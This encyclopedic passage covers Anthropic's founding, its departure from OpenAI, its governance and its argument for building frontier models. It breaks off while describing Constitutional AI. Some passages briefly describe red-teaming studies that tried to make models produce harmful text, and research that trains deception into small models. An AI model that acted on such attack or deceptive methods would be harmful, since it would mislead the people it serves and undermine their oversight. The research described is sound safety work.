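# Anthropic: its history and the argument it was founded on

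## The departure from OpenAI and the company it produced

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and as an assistant for programming and office work. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021, and by September 2026 it had about 5,300 employees. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On 19 November, its shares began trading on the Nasdaq after the largest public offering on record. Its market value at the end of that day was about $1.3 trillion, counting only outstanding shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its founders started the company on the argument that people who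 worry about what AI could do should build the most capable AI themselves.

### Some terms

Claude is a large language model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next word fragment in an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answers slightly more likely. Nobody programs grammar or chemistry into the model. It picks up some of both because they help it predict the text. Later stages of training teach it to answer questions and follow instructions.

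All of this uses compute, meaning the chips, data centres and running time a developer needs to train and operate its models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. That standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model from 2020 would be weak by today's standard.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in line with human values and intentions. It is narrower than safety. A perfectly obedient model used by someone planning a cyberattack is a safety problem but not an alignment problem in the usual sense.

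Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, influenced Anthropic's culture. Part of the movement treats AI risk as a priority, reasoning that a catastrophe that ended or crippled humanity would outweigh almost any other harm. The movement also has a family connection to the company through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later sat on OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

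### What the founders built at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders promised not to put speed ahead of safety. Dario Amodei, who had a doctorate in biophysics, joined in 2016 after Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, recruited him over dinner, according to Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing*. He rose to vice-president of research. His sister Daniela worked there on safety and policy, and Jack Clark, a former reporter, ran policy. Mint's *IPO* reports that Chris Olah arrived from Google Brain in 2018, Tom Brown returned the same year to lead research engineering, and Jared Kaplan, a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, worked as a research consultant.

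In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Amodei co-wrote the paper describing it. OpenAI held back the full version until November, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text.

Then, in January 2020, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with Brown and Dario Amodei among the co-authors. They trained language models of many sizes, on varying amounts of text and compute, and measured each model's loss, a score of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along a power law. Given enough data and training time, it followed

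$L(N) \approx (N_c/N)^{0.076}$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the measurements. The exponent is small, so progress is expensive. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16 per cent, and ten times the compute, spent as efficiently as possible, cuts it by about 11 per cent. But some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which meant that a laboratory could estimate how well a model would predict text before paying to train it. (Loss is only a stand-in for ability. The formula gives no hint of which particular skills will turn up at which size.)

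GPT-3 put the idea into practice in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Brown was the paper's first author and Benjamin Mann its second, and Kaplan, McCandlish, Clark and Dario Amodei were also co-authors. The people who left OpenAI over how it was handling a dangerous technology had done much to show that the technology worked, and critics have since accused them of speeding up the race they feared.

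### The Microsoft deal and the way out

Models of this size cost more than donations could cover. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" arm, which could take investors' money but limited their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

The most detailed account of what this did to the Amodeis' relations with Altman is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, which draws partly on Dario Amodei's notes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the relevant passages in *OpenAI #16*. The quarrel began with a clause in OpenAI's charter known as "merge and assist". Tech Brew, summarising the investigation, describes it as a commitment to stop competing if another developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and to give that rival OpenAI's resources. During the Microsoft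 negotiations, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger.

The provision undermined OpenAI's promise to join forces with a safer rival, because any merger would need its largest investor's consent. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. By this account, he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then had a colleague confirm it. Altman told the reporters that he does not remember this.

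Some months later Altman called in both siblings and said a senior executive had told him they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying so. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied making the accusation, and Daniela Amodei told him he had just made it. Altman says he accused the two only of "political behavior".

In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. On 29 December it announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. The sources differ slightly on when the others left. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, dates the whole group's exit to 2020, while Mint dates Brown's to 2021. Both fit a departure spread over a few weeks around the new year. Anthropic was incorporated in Delaware on 26 January 2021 and raised $124 million in its first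 funding round that May.

### Why they left

People usually explain the split by saying that OpenAI neglected safety, that it became too commercial, or that its leaders could not be trusted. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

The founders have spoken about safety under their own names. In a July 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann said, "We felt like safety wasn't the top priority there." News reports of the stock market listing repeat much the same claim as settled history. Mann was present and sounds sincere, but he was speaking four and a half years after the departure, as a senior figure at OpenAI's main competitor, which markets itself on safety. His statement also doesn't mention any decision that an outsider could check.

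OpenAI gave no hint of a quarrel when it announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, but companies seldom air disputes in such announcements, so this is weak evidence that there was none. The company wrote that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and Altman thanked him and wished him and his co-founders well. OpenAI also wrote that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, but the prediction about products has not held up.

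That forecast may have contributed to the second explanation, that the group left because OpenAI had gone commercial. Dario Amodei has rejected it. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that they had not left over the Microsoft deal and had not objected to commercialisation, since he had himself worked on commercialising GPT-3. He said the dispute was over how to do these things, and he had concluded that it was more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision. This can be reconciled with the New Yorker's account, because his recorded complaint was about one provision in the contract, a veto that undid a safety commitment, and he had been willing to see the deal go ahead with the commitment intact. Anthropic also had a commercial chatbot on the market by March 2023. Of the three explanations, opposition to commerce as such has the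 least evidence to support it.

Distrust of the leadership has the most specific evidence. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," Amodei wrote in his notes. The notes come from one party to the quarrel, and the fullest account of the coup conversation rests partly on an unnamed person who heard about it secondhand. But the veto was a term in a contract, and Altman's reply concerns his memory of an argument about it. Clark also told the reporters about an earlier scheme, known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan", in which the company would play governments off against one another for funding. He said that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma in which not paying would feel dangerous. Page Hedley, another former employee, recalled being horrified that colleagues were discussing a sale to Vladimir Putin. Executives dropped the plan after several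 employees talked of quitting, and Brockman maintains that he never meant it seriously. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was not a close friend of Amodei's, came to a similar view of Altman and took it to the board in 2023. His evidence cannot explain a departure three years earlier, but it makes personal rivalry a less convincing explanation for Amodei's view.

As an OpenAI board member, Karnofsky objected to the capped-profit conversion because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit, and he voted against it, according to notes from the time. But the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. He is married to Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness.

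The complaint about safety was hard to separate from the complaint about trust, because OpenAI's safety commitments were promises that its own leaders would interpret and could bargain away. Nobody outside the company could enforce them. Someone who believed in the commitments but doubted the leaders had little reason to stay. Anthropic had the same problem, since outsiders would have to take its founders' promises on trust.

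### Seven founders or eight

Sources count seven or eight founders, depending on whether they include Mann. He has worked at Anthropic since its first month, and interviewers introduce him as a co-founder. Anthropic acknowledges in its listing prospectus that he is "often referred to as a co-founder", Protos noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*, but he is not a member of Founder LLC, the entity that holds the founders' votes. Its members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

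Founder LLC owns a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide. Their personal holdings are also nearly equal, at 241 to 246 million shares each, according to figures that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from the amended prospectus. Mann may well be a founder in the ordinary sense of having been there at the start, but control of the company rests with the seven.

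### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic's founders had seen an investor's terms weaken a nonprofit's charter, but they chose to form a for-profit company, a Delaware public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by a law professor and two lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes the choice to the founders' belief that safety and commercial success go together, and that outside laws and norms did not yet constrain AI developers. The company therefore needed a form that could attract investors and still let it turn down profit.

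Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have less of that freedom. They owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and can look after other people's interests only if doing so ultimately benefits the stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted to protect its public-spirited culture. The court held that they could not use a for-profit corporation to pursue such aims at the stockholders' expense.

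Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit written into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's website says that Delaware law "expressly permits" this balancing, but the statute requires it. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

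Suppose Anthropic's board has a finished model and a rival is about to release a similar one. The directors could hold theirs back for six months of testing and lose customers, or they could release it that week. Either choice would almost certainly be lawful if they had studied the question and had no personal stake in the answer. The company's legal form protects directors equally whether they give up profit for safety or safety for profit. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

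Only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company they need 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The listing therefore lowered Anthropic's threshold from 2 per cent of the company, worth about $26 billion at the close of the first day's trading, to $2 million, or roughly 20,600 shares. The other people whose interests the directors must weigh, such as Claude users, workers who lose their jobs to the technology and members of the public who fear a catastrophe, cannot sue under this rule. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the law does not require it to publish the report or have anyone outside check it.

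Because the courts exert so little pressure, much depends on who picks the directors, and Anthropic later gave a separate trust the power to elect most of them. The wording of the public benefit gives directors only loose guidance. In a February 2026 post, the software developer Simon Willison looked through certificates that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. The 2021 version, as Willison (2026) quotes it, commits Anthropic to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions give the purpose as humanity's long-term benefit instead. Both wordings make developing advanced AI part of the public benefit, so they would only partly support a director who came to think that the responsible course was to stop building it.

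## The argument that making AI safe requires building the most capable models

The fullest early account of why a company worried about AI should build it is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic wrote there that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. The essay has no numbered steps, but together with what Dario Amodei has written since, it yields five premises:

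1. Powerful AI will arrive soon, even if any one developer abstains.
2. Researchers can study some safety problems only on frontier models.
3. A developer at the frontier gains influence over the industry's norms and over the law.
4. These gains outweigh the competition that the developer adds.
5. The company can stay bound to its purpose while it earns the money that the frontier costs.

If all five premises are true, a safety-minded developer reduces the risk from AI by building frontier models itself, which is Anthropic's founding argument. Research and influence are separate benefits, so the argument might still hold if only one of them were real. It would be hard to defend if premise 1, 4 or 5 were false.

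### Whether powerful AI arrives regardless

Anthropic based its forecast on the scaling laws that its founders had measured at OpenAI. GPT-3 had taken about 250 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Anthropic guessed that the best models of early 2023 had taken about 50 times as much as GPT-3, and it expected compute to grow roughly another thousandfold over the next five years. It conceded that extrapolating from such figures requires intuition, but it thought they supported a more than 10 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years.

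A forecast like this gives people a reason to prepare. It doesn't show that a company achieves nothing by abstaining, because the forecast already includes whatever companies like Anthropic do to make it come true. Anthropic supplies the missing step in a later text, quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. The company calls its position a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. The best evidence that it is coming regardless is that several companies are close together. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one of them stopped, the others would probably still build powerful AI at about the same time.

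But racing may help make the premise true. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too. Each company sees that its rivals won't stop, concludes that stopping alone is pointless, and by continuing gives the others the same reason to continue. The small gaps between developers are as consistent with this explanation as with Amodei's.

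Anthropic's defenders can answer that OpenAI had already built GPT-3 when the founders left, though the answer is slightly weaker because the founders helped build it. This is a decent reason to think powerful AI would have arrived without Anthropic, but a poor reason to think it would have arrived just as soon. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. By that estimate, a company that brought powerful AI forward by a year would do serious harm, even if the technology was inevitable.

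The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the urgency instead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, as they did with electricity, and they reject the idea that technology sets its own course. Rapid progress in the models doesn't refute their timescale, because people's adoption of AI can lag far behind what the models can do. If they are right, society has more time to adapt than Anthropic assumed, and a safety-minded company has less need to hurry.

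### Research that needs a frontier model

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on the largest models:

- Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Certain safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge.
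- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

An obvious objection is that researchers can have access to a frontier model without owning one. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote. It said that sending a model questions and reading its answers isn't enough for research that involves examining the model's internal computations or retraining it, and that a laboratory has to develop models itself to do such research.

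The footnote makes a good case for deep access, but deep access is not the same as ownership. The best evidence for this objection is Amodei's later promise to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic. WPXI reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. But Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The strongest argument for ownership is probably that a competitor can withdraw a researcher's access.

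The premise is also narrower than it first appears. Anthropic planned to study deception by training it into small models too weak to do damage, and it said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. Anthropic worried that cautious laboratories would end up working on systems far behind the best. A laboratory only a few months behind could do most of the same research, so the premise gives no reason to be first. The premise also does not require selling anything. Anthropic says it used its first Claude model for safety research before offering Claude to the public.

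### Race to the top

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" to describe how a frontier developer influences its rivals. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said in October 2026 that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry by building the technology responsibly, and that this strategy works only for a company at the frontier.

Amodei has described how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, he told a conference in 2024 that after five such messages "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. Amodei says customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. He claims the method works "almost without fail", but in that passage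 he calls the practice "X" and names no company, so nobody can check the claim. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates will praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

Regulators are a slower route. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach certain capabilities. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company can test and improve. Governments can encourage that process, and lawmakers can then require the concrete practices that result.

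The pressure should be strongest on companies that compete with Anthropic for the same engineers and customers. A Chinese developer loses little if an applicant in San Francisco prefers Anthropic. Even among close competitors, the effect depends largely on what they would give up by adopting the practice.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 10 from their models, and each can adopt a safety practice or skip it. If only one adopts it, that developer gains recruits and customers worth 3 from the other. The practice costs 1 in the cheap case and 7 in the costly case. These numbers are invented.

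| Who adopts the practice | Earnings if it costs 1 | Earnings if it costs 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A 9, B 9 | A 3, B 3 |
| Only A | A 12, B 7 | A 6, B 7 |
| Only B | A 7, B 12 | A 7, B 6 |
| Neither | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |

If the practice is cheap, A does better by adopting it whatever B does. A ends up with 12 instead of 10 if B skips it, and 9 instead of 7 if B adopts it. The same is true of B, so both adopt it and end up with 9. The companies are slightly poorer than if neither had adopted it, and the public gets a safer product.

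Suppose the practice is costly. If B skips it, A earns 10 by skipping it too and 6 by adopting it. If B adopts it, A earns 7 by skipping it and 3 by adopting it. B faces the same choice, so neither company adopts it. If A goes first out of principle, it earns less and B doesn't follow. In this example, companies adopt a practice on their own only if it costs less than the 3 it brings in. But a fine of 5 for skipping the costly practice would make both companies adopt it.

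The pledge on outside evaluators shows that a company can copy a promise more easily than it can carry it out. On the day Amodei announced the pledge, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. That was a quick success for the race to the top, but the trouble Mowshowitz describes began when the companies had to give evaluators access.

A safeguard can also drive customers away. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives a precedent from aviation, in which pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

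The market can also influence Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz repeats a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. They include the company's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic has to stay in front to have any influence, its competitors set its pace. Mowshowitz thinks a company could lead by example from second or joint first place, and he says Amodei admits this.

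Amodei answered Calvin with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models, its most capable tier, in February 2026 but waited until June to release them generally, while it strengthened the safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months. If his account is right, Anthropic can resist market pressure even when that hurts it commercially. But the race to the top depends on rivals copying Anthropic, and these decisions don't show whether they did.

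Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned that curbs on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, risked "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal, according to Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*. Both Meta and Anthropic have a financial stake in whether these models are restricted.

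### Whether the gains outweigh the added competition

Anthropic recognised this problem from the start. It wrote in 2023 that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act and said it generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable. It did not estimate how much its existence would speed up the race.

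Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives illustrative odds that make the case for staying in the race clearer. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if someone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. If $q$ is the chance that Anthropic gets there first, the chance of a good outcome is

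$0.8q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 + 0.2q$

if it stays, and 0.6 if it leaves. Staying looks better however small $q$ is, as long as it is above zero.

This calculation leaves out the objection that Anthropic's presence may make everyone hurry, which would lower the odds whoever wins. If that loss is $d$, staying is better only if $d$ is smaller than $0.2q$. With a one in four chance of Anthropic getting there first, the limit on $d$ is 5 percentage points. If Anthropic's example also raised its rivals' odds from 60 to 64 per cent, the limit would be 8 points. The dispute comes down to how large $d$ is, how far Anthropic's odds exceed its rivals', and how much the rivals learn from it, none of which anyone has measured.

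Mowshowitz doubts that the rivals would learn enough. He thinks the standard Anthropic sets is still "woefully inadequate", and that a race towards it therefore doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence. In his notes on the 2023 essay *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that it doesn't discuss how other laboratories would respond to Anthropic, or why they would pay attention to its safety research. Amodei partly answers this in his later account of recruits and rivals, but he still doesn't estimate the harm to be weighed against the benefits.

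### Staying bound to the purpose

Amodei described the last problem bluntly in a quote that became the title of Afifi-Sabet's *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'* (2026). Frontier models cost so much that their developer needs customers and investors, who can make demands of it.

The best case that Anthropic can manage this is partly legal and partly commercial. Its directors can legally turn down profit for the sake of the company's stated purpose. Anthropic also argued in 2023 that some safety research makes models more useful to customers, so serving that purpose can sometimes bring in revenue too. Where the two conflict, Amodei says the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

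Matuschak found this part of the 2023 essay especially weak. He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a company claiming it would resist them needed to explain how. Those incentives have since grown. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the November 2026 share offering. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then pushed it without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

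In reply, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz says he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time. Anthropic gave some reason to worry about this in 2023, when it described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing methods are already largely enough to make AI safe. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but hard work can avert it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company's job is to prove this and sound the alarm. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The promise to stop therefore depends on evidence that could arrive very late, and the people judging it would have a great deal of money at stake.

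### From example to law

In 2023 Anthropic wrote mostly about research. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. Amodei did not sign that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. He has since explained that the models of the time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree.

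In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called voluntary action by companies a "no-brainer" and still asked governments only for limited rules while the evidence built up. By June he thought there was enough evidence, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asked for rules like those for aviation safety, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and government power to block dangerous models. In September, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he called for companies and governments to coordinate a slower pace and for outsiders to verify it.

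On 30 November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and he proposed five elements for a law, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He argued that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

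Amodei is now asking for the equivalent of the fine in the table above. He still believes in leading by example, but no longer expects it to spread the costly practices. He has also narrowed the first premise. He still thinks powerful AI will arrive even if one developer abstains, but now says that developers and governments acting together can change how fast it comes.

This makes it harder to tell what he would think of a pause that everyone joined. His point about authoritarian states wouldn't apply if they had to pause too, though his other two reasons would. Mowshowitz has asked him to say plainly whether he would want such a pause. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Weeks before the November essay, METR estimated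 that Anthropic itself was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### What each premise predicts

1. If powerful AI arrives whoever abstains, then when Anthropic holds a model back, rivals should reach the same capability within months and without hurrying because of anything Anthropic did. It would count against the premise if rivals sped up in response to its releases, or slowed down when it did.

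2. If some safety research needs frontier models, Anthropic should have important results that depended on the inner workings of its largest ones. Results that outsiders could have obtained on small models, or with borrowed access, would not support the case for building a company.

3. If the frontier brings influence, rivals and lawmakers should adopt practices after Anthropic does, cheap ones first. Costly practices should spread only where customers, staff or the law make skipping them expensive. If Anthropic loosens its own rules to match its competitors, the influence is running the wrong way.

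4. If the gains outweigh the added competition, rivals should become safer by more than the extra haste makes them dangerous. This is the hardest prediction to test, because nobody can observe the same years without Anthropic in them.

5. If the company can stay bound to its purpose, it should sometimes give up large amounts of money when no law, customer or public outcry forces it to, and its promises should survive when keeping them becomes expensive. A promise that Anthropic rewrites shortly before it would have to pay for it is evidence against the premise.

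## The model held back in 2022 and the research programme

For its first two years Anthropic published research and sold nothing, though by August 2022 it had a chatbot it could have sold. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its motto had been "show, don't tell". In a typical study from August 2022, people tried to make the company's models, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, produce harmful text. Only the models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks for other researchers to use.

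### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, which had roughly 50 staff, finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he worried about the consequences, and Anthropic kept the model in-house for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

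On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said the company had feared starting an arms race, and he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He was speaking more than three years later, and the story makes his company look good. But Anthropic had given a compatible account in March 2023, when it said it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

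Fear of starting a race can explain Anthropic's delay only until 30 November. After that, the race was under way regardless of what Anthropic did, but the company waited another 15 weeks. More testing, the ordinary work of getting a product ready, or both could explain the extra wait.

NDTV reports that Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of the delay. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its debut, according to a news story that Willison quotes in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. Anthropic would not necessarily have gained that many by releasing first, since ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, and a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve them. Amodei is probably right that the decision was expensive, though any estimate of the amount would be a guess.

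It is harder to show that the delay slowed anyone. If a summer release of Claude had set off the same rush that ChatGPT did in November, the race would have started three to five months sooner, so the decision delayed it by roughly that much at most. The effect may have been smaller. According to the story that Willison summarises, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. Some people who follow AI safety suspect that OpenAI employees had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but one of them put the odds at only about 30 per cent.

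If Hao and Warzel are right, Anthropic's unreleased model led OpenAI, its main rival, to move faster. This only partly fits the first premise of the founding argument, because OpenAI did catch up within months but apparently did so with Anthropic in mind.

The decision is better evidence for the fifth premise, that the company can put its purpose ahead of money. No law required Anthropic to wait, and no customer asked it to. But the company was much smaller then and had no sales to protect.

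### The reported promise to stay behind the frontier

Anthropic's 2023 account implies that, as a rule of thumb, it was more willing to release a model that didn't go far beyond what the public already had. Some people took this for a promise.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described a similar conversation from October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the 2023 essay, had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but "not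 at the actual front".

Anthropic's first releases fitted this description, since Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4. Then, in March 2024, the company launched Claude 3, claiming that it "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". By Anthropic's figures, Opus, the largest of the three Claude 3 models, scored 50.4 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 35.7 per cent for GPT-4. On a broad test of academic knowledge the scores were much closer, at 86.8 and 86.4 per cent. The GPT-4 scores were a year old, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 had done better.

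People can argue about how far Claude 3 moved the frontier, but Anthropic didn't make that argument. When a forum member asked whether the company had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, it said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art.

Staff remember the earlier period differently. One Anthropic researcher wrote that the strategy had seemed "more amorphous" to him before he joined, and that he had hardly heard of any such commitment until Claude 3 came out. A critic replied that another employee had told him the idea was widespread in 2022. The researcher saw what that employee had said and thought the critic had described it inaccurately.

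In April 2023 TechCrunch published extracts from a funding pitch that gave investors a different impression. In it, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A defender of the company pointed out that this doesn't strictly contradict what Moskovitz heard, because a developer can train the best model without releasing it. But Moskovitz and the readers of the pitch would still have had very different ideas of what they were paying for.

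The forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3 on economic grounds. It argues that OpenAI could charge what it likes if it alone had the best product, whereas several comparable products divide the investment and reduce profits. This may be a good reason to have released Claude 3, but it doesn't help someone who gave money or took a job on the understanding that Anthropic wouldn't release such a model.

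Nobody has produced a written promise, but Moskovitz, Branwen and the unnamed employee describe nearly the same policy, and the company's own 2023 account tends to support them. Most likely, Anthropic had an informal practice, let people believe it was firmer than it was, and dropped it without an announcement once Claude was good enough to lead the field. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 bases releases on how dangerous a model is, not on what rivals have released.

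### Training models to behave

Anthropic divides its research into three main areas: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model; alignment training, which is meant to shape how a model behaves; and societal impacts, which covers how people use AI, for example through the company's Economic Index. If the second premise is right, some of this research could not have been done without a frontier model.

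The best-known result in alignment training is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. They wanted to train a chatbot to be harmless without paying people to label harmful answers, and they did it in three steps:

1. They took a model trained only to be helpful, which would go along with bad requests, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these and a model had written the rest.
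2. The model criticised each of its answers in the light of a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers.
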